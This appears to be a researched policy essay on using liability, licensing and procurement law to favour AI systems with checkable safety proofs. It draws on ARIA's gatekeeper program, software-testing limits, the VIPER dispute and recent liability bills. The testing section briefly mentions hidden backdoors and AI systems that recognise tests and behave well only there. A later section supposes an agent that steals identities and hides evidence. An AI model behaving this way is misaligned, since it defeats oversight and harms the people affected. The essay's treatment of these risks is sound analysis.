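# Liability, licensing and procurement rules that favor verified AI systems

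## What are verified AI systems, and why would the law favor them?

A verified AI system comes with independently checkable evidence that it meets a stated specification under stated assumptions. Most AI systems on sale today come only with test results, which are weaker evidence and often the developer's own. Some researchers want verified systems to replace unverified ones, at least in jobs where a failure could do great damage, and three domestic legal tools could encourage this change without a treaty. Legislatures can make firms pay for the harm that unverified systems cause, regulators can bar such systems from running critical infrastructure, and governments can decline to buy them.

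An electricity grid operator that wants AI to help balance its network might choose between two systems. One is a capable general-purpose agent that its maker has tested at length, and that can also draft reports and schedule repair crews. The other is a narrower controller that does one job and comes with a proof that it keeps the voltage at every substation within limits. The example is idealized, because such proofs are still hard to get for neural networks, but it shows the trade-off between a wider range of abilities and proof that a system stays within its limits.

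### What the guarantee consists of

The narrower controller is an example of what *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls guaranteed safe AI. These systems have a quantitative safety guarantee, which a verifier produces from a safety specification and a world model.

The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. For the grid, it would include the physics of the lines and transformers, the voltage's response to each command the controller can send, and some account of uncertainty. Some uncertain events can be assigned probabilities, as in a wind forecast. For others, such as what a large factory will do during a strike, the model can list the possible behaviors, and the proof must then hold for all of them. Under the definition, the model should cover every future effect that bears on the specification,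 erring on the side of caution where it can. Without a world model, a verifier could only prove things about the controller's outputs, such as that no command exceeds a certain size, and not about their effect on the voltage, which is what the operator cares about.

The safety specification states precisely which effects are acceptable. It might require every connected substation to stay within 5 percent of its nominal voltage, with at most a one-in-a-million chance of failure on any given day. Engineers who design automatic controllers routinely write such specifications, as Dalrymple and colleagues note, whereas nobody has a good formal statement of what it means for a chatbot never to give harmful advice. This is largely why the product with the proof is also the narrower one. Even a precise specification can be the wrong one. A controller could keep every connected substation within the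 voltage limit by cutting off a suburb, and the proof would still be valid. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore has one heading for specification and validation, which concern the system's purpose, and another for verification, which concerns whether the system works as specified.

The verifier then supplies the guarantee. The strongest form is a formal proof that the controller meets the specification in every case the model covers. The second strongest is a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, which the true probability cannot exceed if the model is right. The weakest is an asymptotic guarantee, an estimate of the risk that converges on a correct bound as the computation runs longer. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, with a proof short enough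 for people to read and check. They put the threshold for strong guarantees at level 8, and methods that offer only asymptotic guarantees at levels 6 and 7. The definition of guaranteed safe AI therefore includes some systems that fall below its proponents' own threshold for strong guarantees, and a regulator would not know how far off the current risk estimates for those systems might be.

All of these guarantees are relative to the world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how much errors in the model weaken them. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a controller that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose the grid controller acts once a minute and ε is one in a million. The probability that it stays safe is then at least 99.86 percent over a day, but this lower bound falls to 59 percent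 over a year, or 525,600 steps. One remedy they suggest is to approve the system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or hand over to a safe mode.

Tests and audits are a different sort of evidence, and the differences matter once money or permission depends on them.

| Evidence | What the grid operator receives | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | A certificate that the limits hold in every case the world model covers, which a small program can check | Whether the model and the limits are right |
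| Quantitative bound | A ceiling on the probability of breaching the limits, relative to the model | Whether the model and the limits are right, and whether the ceiling is low enough |
| Test | The maker's record of how the agent behaved in the cases the maker tried | Every case that nobody tried |
| Audit | An outsider's test results, or an outsider's review of the maker's work | The untried cases again, though the maker no longer marks its own work |

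An AI system can count as verified if it has a proof or a quantitative bound and outsiders can check the evidence, but not if it has only been tested or audited.

A long record of clean tests gives less assurance than a bound, because it applies only to conditions like those of the tests. A self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in probably fails less than once in a million miles under similar conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that other drivers may grow more aggressive around such cars once they get used to them, and then the old figure no longer applies even though the car is the same. Attackers also look for the cases that testers missed. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT over several months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of release. Dalrymple and colleagues also cite bridges: about a quarter of those built in the 1870s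 collapsed within the decade, while better theory later brought failures below 0.4 percent per decade. Better materials and inspection presumably deserve some of the credit, but a theory of why a structure holds does let engineers draw some conclusions about loads they have never tried.

### Gatekeepers and the strategy behind them

For a single grid, preferring the proof is ordinary engineering caution. David Dalrymple, who often writes as davidad, had a larger aim. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, he asked what kind of AI system could help end the "acute risk period", roughly the years in which somebody might build an AI that causes a catastrophe, without adding a catastrophic risk of its own. He proposed that engineers specify the absence of catastrophe and perhaps a few bounded jobs, such as supplying clean water, rather than everything that people value. This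 would give people more time. According to *Safety First*, a post on the Alignment Forum, he calls the idea that such a limited specification is enough the deontic sufficiency hypothesis.

The idea became a funding program at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that pays for high-risk research. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) centers the program on a "gatekeeper", an AI meant to understand the real-world consequences of another AI agent's actions and keep that agent within agreed limits. ARIA's launch announcement, *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), gave balancing electricity grids as one of its two examples.

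Dalrymple proposed to build gatekeepers out of frontier models, the most capable general models of the day. Some copies would help engineers write the world model and the specification in a form that people can audit. Others would search for a proof that a given controller meets the specification. A simple checking program would accept or reject the result, and because that program would itself be formally verified (mathematically proven to meet its own specification), nobody would need to trust the AI that searched for the proof. A training process would reshape a powerful model into a network that is easier to verify. While the controller ran, a monitor would compare sensor readings with the world model. A backup controller would take over if the readings did not match the model or if the main controller's next action failed its check. The backup would perform less well but have stronger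 guarantees. The grid needs a backup because an operator cannot respond to an anomaly by just switching the controller off.

Systems like these were supposed to supply enough of AI's economic benefits that governments and companies would have less reason to deploy unconstrained agents. Under Dalrymple's rough definition of "enough", scientists would have to agree that the verified approach could reduce the danger from rogue AI to an acceptable level in under 15 years, and that it would yield more than 5 percent of the value of unconstrained AI in the meantime.

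Those thresholds come from a small game-theoretic model in which two players each choose between safe and mainstream AI designs. Safe designs lower the chance of an accident, but for the first T years they earn only a fraction of what unconstrained AI would. With a discount rate of 5.33 percent a year, a safe player who earns about 17 percent of the value for ten years still keeps some 66 percent of the discounted total. Fifteen years at 5 percent leaves just under half, nearly all of which arrives after the wait is over. The argument therefore depends more on a short wait than on profits in the meantime. If the terms are good enough, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which each player does best by matching the other's choice to be cautious or to race. Each side's choice then depends on what it expects of the other, and a global scientific consensus would help by shaping those expectations.

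A commenter on the LessWrong post *Bounded AI might be viable* doubts the whole mechanism, arguing that a world reasonable enough to stop because bounded AI already gave it plenty of value would not be rushing ahead now. The commenter adds that persuading the leading laboratories would not be enough, since many others will soon be able to build powerful systems. This seems right about voluntary restraint, but it has less force against a rule that raises the cost of the unconstrained product or bars it from certain jobs. Such a rule does not depend on developers being satisfied with what they have, though they do have to be within its reach.

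### How ARIA's plan changed

ARIA has since dropped much of the original design. In ARIA's November interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that each frontier model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations. He now expected many of the abilities the program had planned to fund to emerge without its funding, and thought he would more likely than not fund none of the teams applying to develop them. ARIA stopped the selection and moved £18 million into open-source tools for writing and checking proofs.

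ARIA then dropped its planned funding call for cyber-physical applications, which would have covered a grid controller, and shifted the emphasis to cybersecurity. According to *Safeguarded AI*, the web page of the £59 million program, ARIA did this because fast progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might stay out of open circulation. This affects the strategy as well as the budget, because a gatekeeper offers much less protection when anyone can get the same abilities without going through it.

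Nora Ammann then succeeded Dalrymple as director, and he became an adviser. Her version of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, appeared in May 2026. The first version was meant to build consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable gatekeepers. Ammann thinks timely international consensus on this has become less likely, so she turns the program toward "societal resilience", which in practice means secure software, secure hardware and infrastructure that can withstand attack. She leaves certified controllers with a monitor and a backup for later. She also concedes that a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may not be tractable. She looks instead to neural certificates, mathematical objects that a computer can learn by training and then check with far less computation than it took to find them. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration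 was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids and water systems now depend on. The grid operator may well buy a verified firewall first and a verified controller some years later.

Ammann's answer to the missing consensus is resilience rather than regulation. But the first thesis was also meant to refute the objection that nobody would use verified systems even if they worked, because the economy would adopt mainstream AI instead. ARIA meant to do this by showing a real organization running a verified system in production. A legislature can address the same objection by changing what adoption costs and earns, and it can start before other countries agree. Ammann observes that a proof is useful only if other parties will act on it, and she gives a regulator as one example.

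Verified systems also suit the way regulators already treat aircraft and nuclear plants. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that above some level of risk, the developer should have to show that a system is safe. A quantitative guarantee makes that requirement concrete. The public can set a tolerable frequency for accidents of a given size, and the developer has to state every assumption behind its claim to meet that limit. Outsiders can then challenge the assumptions, which is hard to do with test results.

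### What the law can change in the operator's decision

Suppose the proved controller costs the operator £4 million more than the general agent over its working life, including the cost of the delay and the lost value of the side jobs the agent would have done. This £4 million is the verification cost gap, and liability, licensing and procurement rules each affect it differently.

Under negligence, a common default rule for accidents, a firm pays only when its failure to take reasonable care caused the harm. If the agent blacks out a city and a court finds that everyone involved tested and supervised it as careful firms do, the victims bear the loss, and spending the £4 million on the proved controller would have saved the operator little in damages. Under strict liability, the firm pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. The proved controller then becomes the cheaper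 choice if it cuts the operator's expected damages by more than £4 million. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute wants to use strict liability to create this incentive for highly autonomous general systems.

A licence is the official permission required to build, sell or operate a system. If the regulator licenses only verified controllers for the grid, the operator no longer weighs the £4 million against anything, because it cannot legally use the general agent. The regulator has to decide what counts as verified, and a mistake either shuts out useful systems or lets in bad ones.

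Procurement preferences are gentler because they leave private buyers free to choose. They give some products an advantage, or sole eligibility, in government purchasing, which enlarges the market for verified systems. Dalrymple and colleagues expect much of the cost of verification to lie in specifications and methods that developers can reuse, so a developer with fifty public customers can spread that cost far more thinly than one with five. A privately owned grid operator would be affected only indirectly, through a lower price for the proved controller.

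## What could a court, regulator or buyer accept as proof of safety?

Liability, licensing and procurement rules all need a standard that separates verified systems from unverified ones. A court would apply it after an accident, a regulator before deployment, and a buyer when comparing bids. Tests of practical length are too short to show that a system is safe from rare disasters, although a test record would be the easiest proof to write into law, since every developer has one.

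### Why test hours run out

If a controller fails at random, at a constant rate of λ failures an hour, the probability that it runs for n hours without a failure is e^(−λn). This probability falls to 5 percent when λ is about 3/n, so n failure-free hours of testing rule out higher failure rates at 95 percent confidence. At that confidence level, 3,000 failure-free hours support a claim of less than one failure per thousand hours. A claim of less than one failure per billion hours requires three billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years.

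Civil transport aircraft are required to have at most a one-in-a-billion chance per hour of a catastrophic failure condition, according to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. The limit does not cover software faults, for which aviation certifiers rely on other evidence.

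In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated the expected wait for the first failure of a system that fails once in a billion ten-hour missions. The wait is 1.14 million years with one copy on test and still 114 years with 10,000. They noted that budgets for such systems rarely covered more than ten copies.

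Testers can now run many copies of the software at once, and a simulated grid can run faster than real time. Butler and Finelli's figures allow for this too. If a system receives one input a minute, like the grid controller in the earlier example, and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 1,900 years. A data center running 2,000 tests at once would finish in about a year. For a slow and narrow system, computing power may therefore no longer be the main obstacle. But the result holds only if the simulator matches the grid, just as a proof holds only if its world model is accurate. The testers also have to choose inputs in the proportions that the real grid would produce, and they need some way to tell whether each response was right.

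According to Littlewood and Strigini, if an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees t₀ hours without failure, the probability of another t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). A thousand failure-free hours therefore give an even chance of a thousand more. An observer who wants an even chance of a million, but will test for only a thousand, must essentially have believed the system was that reliable before the test began. A court that accepted a short test as evidence of very high reliability would be relying on some other reason for confidence, and should ask what that reason is.

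Updates weaken the evidence from earlier testing, because a repair can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except to run the repaired program for a long time. The faults that survive early testing also tend to cause errors only rarely. In data they cite from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. An AI developer that changes its model every few weeks never builds up a long record for any one version.

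All of this assumes that the system behaves in service as it did in testing. Dalrymple and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that an AI system will. Someone could plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing its trigger, or the system could recognize the test environment and behave well only there.

Adding a second system to watch the first helps less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest. If two safeguards each miss one attack in a thousand and fail independently, both miss the same attack once in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues mention this kind of calculation for groups of models that screen malicious inputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption on ordinary software by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. Butler and Finelli report that the versions failed together far more often than they would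 have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this to some inputs being hard for every programmer. Two language models trained on much the same text are probably even less independent than two teams of programmers.

Tests can still settle more modest claims. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that developers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. If society can tolerate one failure per 10,000 hours, 30,000 hours of testing without a failure are enough, and ten copies running at once can finish them in about four months. A rule could reasonably allow an audited test record as proof for a warehouse robot but require verification for a controller that could cause a nationwide blackout.

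### What a proof leaves open

A proof avoids the sampling problem because it covers every case in the model, but Littlewood and Strigini saw two problems with relying on one. The first is that the people or programs that produce proofs make mistakes. If someone finds an error in a proof, the true failure rate could be anything from very low to very high. Littlewood and Strigini expected better techniques to reduce this problem a good deal.

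They considered the second problem more fundamental. A proof applies to a formal description of the product and its environment, and the real product may differ from the description. Bridge builders deal with this by making the structure stronger than the calculation requires. Programmers have no good equivalent, because software usually fails on particular combinations of events rather than from too much of some measurable stress, and there is no obvious way to build in a margin against those combinations.

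The loophole that lets the grid controller cut off a suburb is only one possible mismatch. The world model might also leave out how thousands of new home batteries respond to a price change. Or the operator might install a different controller from the one the proof covers, perhaps because the supplier retrained it the month before.

Identical code can behave differently on different hardware. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* reports that four types of calculator gave four answers to the same compound-interest problem, ranging from $293,539.16 to $334,858.18, because they handled rounding and very small numbers differently. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may therefore not cover a controller running on a chip that rounds.

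### The VIPER dispute

A British judge nearly had to decide what counts as a proof. In 1986 a Cabinet Office advisory council suggested eventually requiring mathematical proof for any computer system whose failure could cause more than ten deaths. Three researchers at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a Ministry of Defence laboratory, were developing VIPER, a microprocessor that might meet such a rule. It was the only commercial microprocessor with a claimed mathematical proof that its design was correct.

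MacKenzie, a sociologist who studied the episode, presents the proof as a chain linking four descriptions of the chip. The top one specified what each instruction should do, the bottom one set out the logic gates, and the other two were intermediate designs. John Cullyer, who led the team, proved the first link on paper in three weeks. Avra Cohn at Cambridge then repeated that proof with a program that makes every logical step explicit, which took six person-months and more than a million steps. She began connecting the top description to the third, but after more than seven million steps, she had concluded by May 1988 that finishing would take far more work than the research interest justified. For the last link, the team had relied on simulation and case-by-case checking.

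By then VIPER was already on its way to market. Charter Technologies, a small English firm, had licensed parts of the technology and was promoting it, while the technical press announced that the design had been mathematically proved free of faults. Cohn worried that the word "proof" would give people a false sense of security. She pointed out that a correct design is only one that matches its formal specification. Mathematics cannot show that the specification captures what the designers intended, or that the physical chip matches the drawing.

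NASA commissioned Computational Logic, a Texas firm that was developing its own formally proven processor, to assess VIPER. Its reviewers, Bishop Brock and Warren Hunt, accepted only Cohn's first link as a formal proof. They concluded that VIPER had been "intensively simulated and informally checked" but not formally verified. Cullyer read a draft and wrote "agreed" repeatedly in the margin.

In January 1991 Charter took the ministry to the High Court, alleging, among other things, that the claim of proof was a misrepresentation. The ministry contested this, and Charter went into liquidation before the case could be heard. Nobody had found a bug in the chips, but they had sold badly because VIPER was too slow and simple for many uses and buyers preferred familiar processors, even those with known bugs.

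The disagreement over the word "proof" was serious. On the strict view, a proof is a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a mechanical rule. Martyn Thomas, who ran the software company Praxis, objected that most of mathematics would then count as unproven. MacKenzie (1996), in *Proof and the computer*, associates the strict view with logicians and a looser view, which he calls rigorous argument, with mathematicians.

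The Ministry of Defence preferred formal proof in the safety-software standard it issued in April 1991, but it allowed a rigorous argument, like those scientists submit to peer review, as a lower level of assurance. It also provided for exceptions. A court would find formal proof much easier to handle because a program can check it, whereas a rigorous argument needs expert witnesses, who may disagree.

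Some disputes would continue even with formal proof, and MacKenzie predicted that they would concern the rules of logic the checking programs use. Many of these programs let a user prove that something exists by showing that its absence would be contradictory, which some mathematicians reject for infinite sets. He knew of no one who had objected to a proof about a computer system on those grounds. A regulator could prevent the dispute by publishing a list of the checkers it accepts. It should also require suppliers to say which steps in their argument a checker has confirmed, since the VIPER claim went wrong on this point.

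### What engineers can verify now

Chip verification has advanced considerably since VIPER. The formal verification of CHERIoT-Ibex, a security-oriented processor core, began as a third-year undergraduate project at the University of Oxford. The chip developer lowRISC has since applied the same framework to its regular Ibex processor. IoT Insider's *lowRISC announces formal verification for CHERIoT-Ibex* explains that these proofs hold for all possible executions, whereas more common methods explore only a limited number of steps. It recommends using a proof alongside conventional tests rather than relying on any single technique.

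The best-known example in software is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel controls which programs can use a computer's memory and devices, so a fault in it can undermine everything else on the machine. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) describes a proof that about 8,700 lines of C code match an abstract specification. The proof took roughly 20 person-years. Of these, 11 were specific to the kernel, five times the roughly 2.2 person-years spent designing and writing it, and the rest went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some assembly code worked correctly, although later work extended it to the compiled program.

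Neural networks are harder to verify because they have no readable structure that a proof can follow. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of prototype collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 neurons. Newer tools can handle much larger networks, but they mostly prove narrow claims, such as that a small change to an image will not change the label the network gives it. A proof about a grid controller has to cover both the network and the physics of the grid, over many successive decisions.

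AI may lower the cost of proofs. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with machine-checked proofs. The models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44 percent in Verus, a verification tool for the Rust language, and 27 percent in Lean, a general theorem prover. On a related test of proof-writing in Dafny, the best result had risen from 68 to 96 percent in about a year. These 2025 figures are for mostly small programs, and newer models very likely do better.

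Someone still has to write the specification. In *VERINA* (2025), Zhe Ye and colleagues asked models to produce code, specifications and proofs in Lean. The best model wrote a sound and complete specification for only about half the tasks, and a successful proof for under 5 percent. The specification score should worry a regulator more, because a proof checker automatically rejects a failed proof but cannot detect a wrong specification.

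No comparable result exists for the open-ended behavior of frontier models. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda that more than 100 participants discussed at an April 2025 conference, acknowledged that the science of building trustworthy AI did not yet cover all risks. It also listed quantitative risk assessment as an important open problem. A year later, ARIA's program was still putting off even certified controllers, a far easier case than a general agent. Better proof search alone will not solve this problem, because someone must first state formally what the agent must not do.

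### Dickson's objections

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson doubts that proofs can give strong guarantees against the AI threats that people fear most. He argues that proofs are about symbols, which match the physical world only approximately. Threats such as an engineered virus involve human bodies and societies, which are too complex to model in the necessary detail. Even with a good model, nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough. He also rejects the idea that a certificate supplied with a product could be enough, because someone would have to keep inspecting the physical installation. He does not expect more advanced AI to remove these limits soon.

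Dalrymple and colleagues agree that a guarantee holds only relative to a model. To handle complexity, they propose making the model deliberately pessimistic, so that the proof covers everything the engineers cannot rule out, and having one proof cover several rival models at once. They add that testing also rests on relatively strong assumptions.

A pessimistic model works well for the grid controller, because engineers know the physics and can measure voltages. It works much less well for a general agent, which affects the world largely through what people do with its output. A model pessimistic enough to cover every reader of every report would probably prevent the agent from writing anything. Dickson seems right about general agents but too skeptical about narrow controllers. His point about inspection applies to both, and a legal definition can accommodate it.

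### A workable definition

A legislature does not need to wait for researchers to close all of these gaps. It can require suppliers to declare them. A statute could treat a system as verified only if the supplier provides:

1. a specification that states precisely what the system must and must not do;
2. the operating conditions under which the claim holds, including the world model and any assumptions about sensors, compilers and chips;
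3. a certificate, in the form of a proof or a quantitative bound, that an outsider can check with software the supplier does not control;
4. a record that ties the certificate to the exact version in service, such as a cryptographic fingerprint of the code and the network's weights;
5. a new certificate before any update that affects the claim.

The third requirement excludes systems that have only passed an audit. *The Singapore Consensus* defines verification more broadly, to include "qualitative or quantitative justifications or guarantees" that a system meets its specification. That definition suits a research agenda, but in a statute it would let a well-argued document count as verification.

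The last requirement could do harm if it delayed an urgent security fix. The statute could let the operator install the fix at once and run the plant on a certified backup until the new certificate arrives. An inspector should also be able to check after deployment whether the installation's operating conditions match the declared assumptions, as Dickson's argument implies.

The two products from the earlier example would fare very differently.

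| Requirement | Grid controller | General agent |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Voltage limits at every substation, plus a limit on disconnecting customers | None that covers reports, repair schedules and advice |
| Operating conditions | Grid physics, sensor accuracy and a stated range of demand | Almost anything a user might ask |
| Certificate | Plausible for a small network, harder for a national grid | Test results only |
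| Link to the deployed version | A fingerprint that the operator checks at each start | Possible if the operator runs its own copy, difficult if the vendor hosts the model |
| Updates | A new certificate, with the backup in charge meanwhile | Nothing to renew |

The agent fails as a whole, but the operator might still be able to use it. Engineers could put a small verified filter between the agent and the grid's switches to block any command that might push the voltage outside the limits. The filter could then qualify as verified for voltage control on that network. The agent would remain unverified, and the filter would not stop a repair schedule that sent a crew to work on a live line.

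The legal status should therefore apply to a specific claim about a specific job, and the certificate should name both. A vendor that sold the agent and filter together as "verified AI" would risk the kind of misrepresentation claim that Charter brought over VIPER.

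## Would strict liability make firms choose verified systems?

Under strict liability, a court only has to decide whether the system caused the harm, so it does not need to define a verified system. A firm that verifies its systems saves money because it has fewer accidents to pay for. Whether the savings cover the cost of verification depends on how much of the harm the firm expects to pay for.

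The economist Steven Shavell worked out much of the theory in the 1980s. His *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) considers accidents in which only the injurer can reduce the risk. Both rules can lead the injurer to take the right precautions if courts set the negligence standard correctly, but only strict liability also gives the injurer a reason to do less of the risky activity. For example, even careful drivers have some accidents, and they have to pay for those accidents under strict liability but not under negligence.

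The grid operator's choice between a general agent and a narrow controller raises the same problem. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor who favors liability as the main tool for governing AI, expects courts in negligence cases to ask whether a company used established safety techniques. They would probably not ask whether it should have built that kind of system. In *The case for AI liability* (2025), Weil notes that after a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to pedestrians.

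### What verification is worth to the firm

An invented example shows when strict liability changes a firm's decision about verification. An AI system that runs part of a power grid can cause an accident that costs other people $2 billion. The chance of such an accident is 5 percent a year if the system is unverified and 0.5 percent if it is verified. Verification costs the firm $30 million a year.

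| Situation | Expected yearly damages, unverified | Expected yearly damages, verified | Value of verification to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm always pays in full | $100 million | $10 million | $90 million |
| The firm has only $400 million in assets | $20 million | $2 million | $18 million |
| Victims recover in 30 percent of cases | $30 million | $3 million | $27 million |

A firm that always pays damages in full will verify, because spending $30 million on verification saves it $90 million in expected damages. A firm with $400 million in assets will not verify, because it cannot lose more than it has and so saves only $18 million, even though verification would prevent just as many accidents. It would need about $667 million in assets for verification to cover its cost. Shavell analyzed this effect of limited assets in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

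A rich firm may also choose not to verify its system if victims often fail to win damages, perhaps because they cannot show that the AI caused the blackout. At a recovery rate of 30 percent, verification is worth $27 million to the firm, slightly less than it costs. The firm would choose verification if the rate rose above one in three, so modest help for victims in getting evidence could change its decision.

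In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell treated both problems as reasons to regulate an activity in advance. The main argument for liability was that firms often know more about their risks than regulators do. AI developers fit that description, but many could also cause far more harm than they could pay for.

Even full strict liability rewards the cheapest way to prevent harm, which will only sometimes be a proof. Suppose that, instead of using the verified system, the firm could cut the yearly chance of an accident to 1 percent by spending $5 million a year on more testing and a human crew ready to take over. With expected damages of $20 million, its total cost would be $25 million, compared with $40 million for the verified system. The firm would choose the testing and crew, and on these figures that would be the right choice.

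The firm also acts on its own estimate of the risk. If its engineers believe the unverified system has a 1 percent chance of an accident when the true figure is 5 percent, the firm will value verification at $10 million and reject it, and may not learn of the mistake until after the blackout.

### How compulsory insurance changes the decision

Suppose a legislature requires the firm with $400 million in assets to carry $2 billion of liability insurance. An insurer that charges exactly its expected losses would charge $100 million a year for the unverified system and $10 million for the verified one. Verification would then save the firm $90 million a year in premiums, as much as it would save a firm that could pay for the whole accident itself. Real premiums would be higher because insurers have expenses and need a profit.

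The firm would not buy this much cover voluntarily, because most of it would pay for losses that bankruptcy already spares the firm. However, the legislature could change this decision without requiring the full $2 billion. If a policy paid the first $267 million and the firm's own assets came next, the lower premium and the lower risk to those assets would together be worth about $30 million. More cover would still be better for victims and give the firm a reason to take costlier precautions.

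This depends on the insurer being able to tell the two systems apart. If it cannot, it will charge the same premium for both, and the firm will save $30 million by not verifying. A machine-checkable certificate helps a lot, because the insurer can run the checking program itself and confirm at each renewal that the certified version is still in service. The insurer still has to estimate the chance that the specification or the world model is wrong.

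Insurance does not correct for a low recovery rate. If victims win only 30 percent of the time, the insurer expects to pay $30 million a year for the unverified system and $3 million for the verified one, and will set premiums accordingly. Weil and Arnold made the general point in *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025), a response to a draft report for California, that without liability, insurance probably will not make companies bear the costs they impose on others.

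### What the American proposals would do

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that courts should extend an old category of strict liability to the creation of powerful AI systems that nobody fully understands. People who blast rock with dynamite or keep a tiger must pay for the resulting injuries even if they were careful, because the activity is uncommon and stays dangerous when done carefully. Courts could apply this rule to AI without new legislation, but companies would not know the rule until a case arose. With a statute, they would know it in advance.

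Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, would reserve the strictest rule for systems that are at once highly autonomous, general and capable. Liability for them would be strict, and also joint and several, so victims could collect the full amount from any responsible party, leaving the parties to divide the bill. This helps when one party is bankrupt or outsiders cannot tell whose work caused the failure. Aguirre also wants executives and board members to be personally liable for gross negligence or willful misconduct, because he expects lawsuits to take years and end in fines that large companies can absorb. A developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or guaranteed safe.

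The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, turns a similar idea into legal text. It makes developers strictly liable if their frontier models cause catastrophic harm, which the bill defines as any of the following:

- the death of at least 100 people;
- serious injury or illness of at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
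- more than $1 billion in property damage within twelve months.

The bill covers any developer that has used more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations in a training run and controls a model that works in at least two cognitive domains and could cause harm on this scale. The 10²⁶ figure is in brackets so that a legislature can choose another. Developers cannot defend themselves by showing that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

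The bill would give a developer no defense, cap on damages or lighter standard for having a proof that verifies its system. In Shavell's model, a firm that can pay for the harm it causes has enough incentive without these, because having fewer accidents reduces the damages it pays. But the bill's opening findings describe harms too large for victims or downstream companies to absorb or insure against. The bill does not require developers to carry insurance or otherwise ensure that they can pay for such harms.

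The bill is also meant to exclude models built and used for one well-defined task in a constrained environment. The proved grid controller would qualify, but so would an unproved controller that did the same job. The bill would therefore push the market from general systems toward narrow ones, whether or not they were verified. Under the exclusion, such a tool is not a "high-capability AI model", but the bill never defines that term, so the drafting needs work.

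The grid operator would owe nothing under the bill, which exempts companies that merely use a frontier model, though other laws could still make the operator pay. Any contract that required the operator to reimburse the developer would be void. The developer could instead raise the agent's price, forbid its use on power grids, or sell it to grid operators only with a verified filter between the agent and the switches. The last option would do the most for verification, but a ban on grid use would be much easier for the developer to write.

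A special rule covers open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. For five years after release, the developer is strictly liable for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe caused by the model or by models derived from it. A small firm that adapted such a model for power grids would be exempt unless it was a frontier developer itself. Victims could therefore sue a developer with more money than the small firm, but that developer would have a strong reason not to release the weights at all.

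Verification could matter more directly under a companion bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), which requires the victim to show that the model was defective. The court would have to consider, among other things, whether the designers had specified operating limits and safety constraints, whether people could realistically intervene, and whether testing had been rigorous and independent enough. A certificate that a verified filter enforced the limits would be strong evidence on the first question, but it would not settle the case, because complying with a regulation or standard does not by itself defeat liability under the bill.

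Under the companion bill, victims could also collect the whole sum from the operator if the agent was defective and the operator's decisions helped cause the blackout. The operator could then seek contributions from the others. Developers would have to keep test results, logs and incident reports for six years, and a court could hold missing records against them. In the invented example, these rules could raise the recovery rate enough to make verification pay.

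Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped to design, would close another gap. Suppose a user tells an agent to start a profitable business, and the agent steals people's identities and hides the evidence. The user may have been careful, and victims may be unable to name a precaution that the developer should have taken. The bill would make the developer liable if the agent's conduct would be wrongful for a human and neither the user nor any company that modified the system intended or could reasonably have foreseen it.

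### What the European directive will do

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI systems and cloud software, but exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. Manufacturers are liable even if they were not at fault, but the victim must normally prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

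Victims of complex software would often be unable to prove this, so the directive tells courts to presume a defect in some situations. They must do so when the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence under a court order, when the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or when it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, courts can also presume a defect or a causal link that the victim shows is likely. If these rules raised the recovery rate in the invented example from 30 to 40 percent, verification would be worth $36 million and the firm would buy it.

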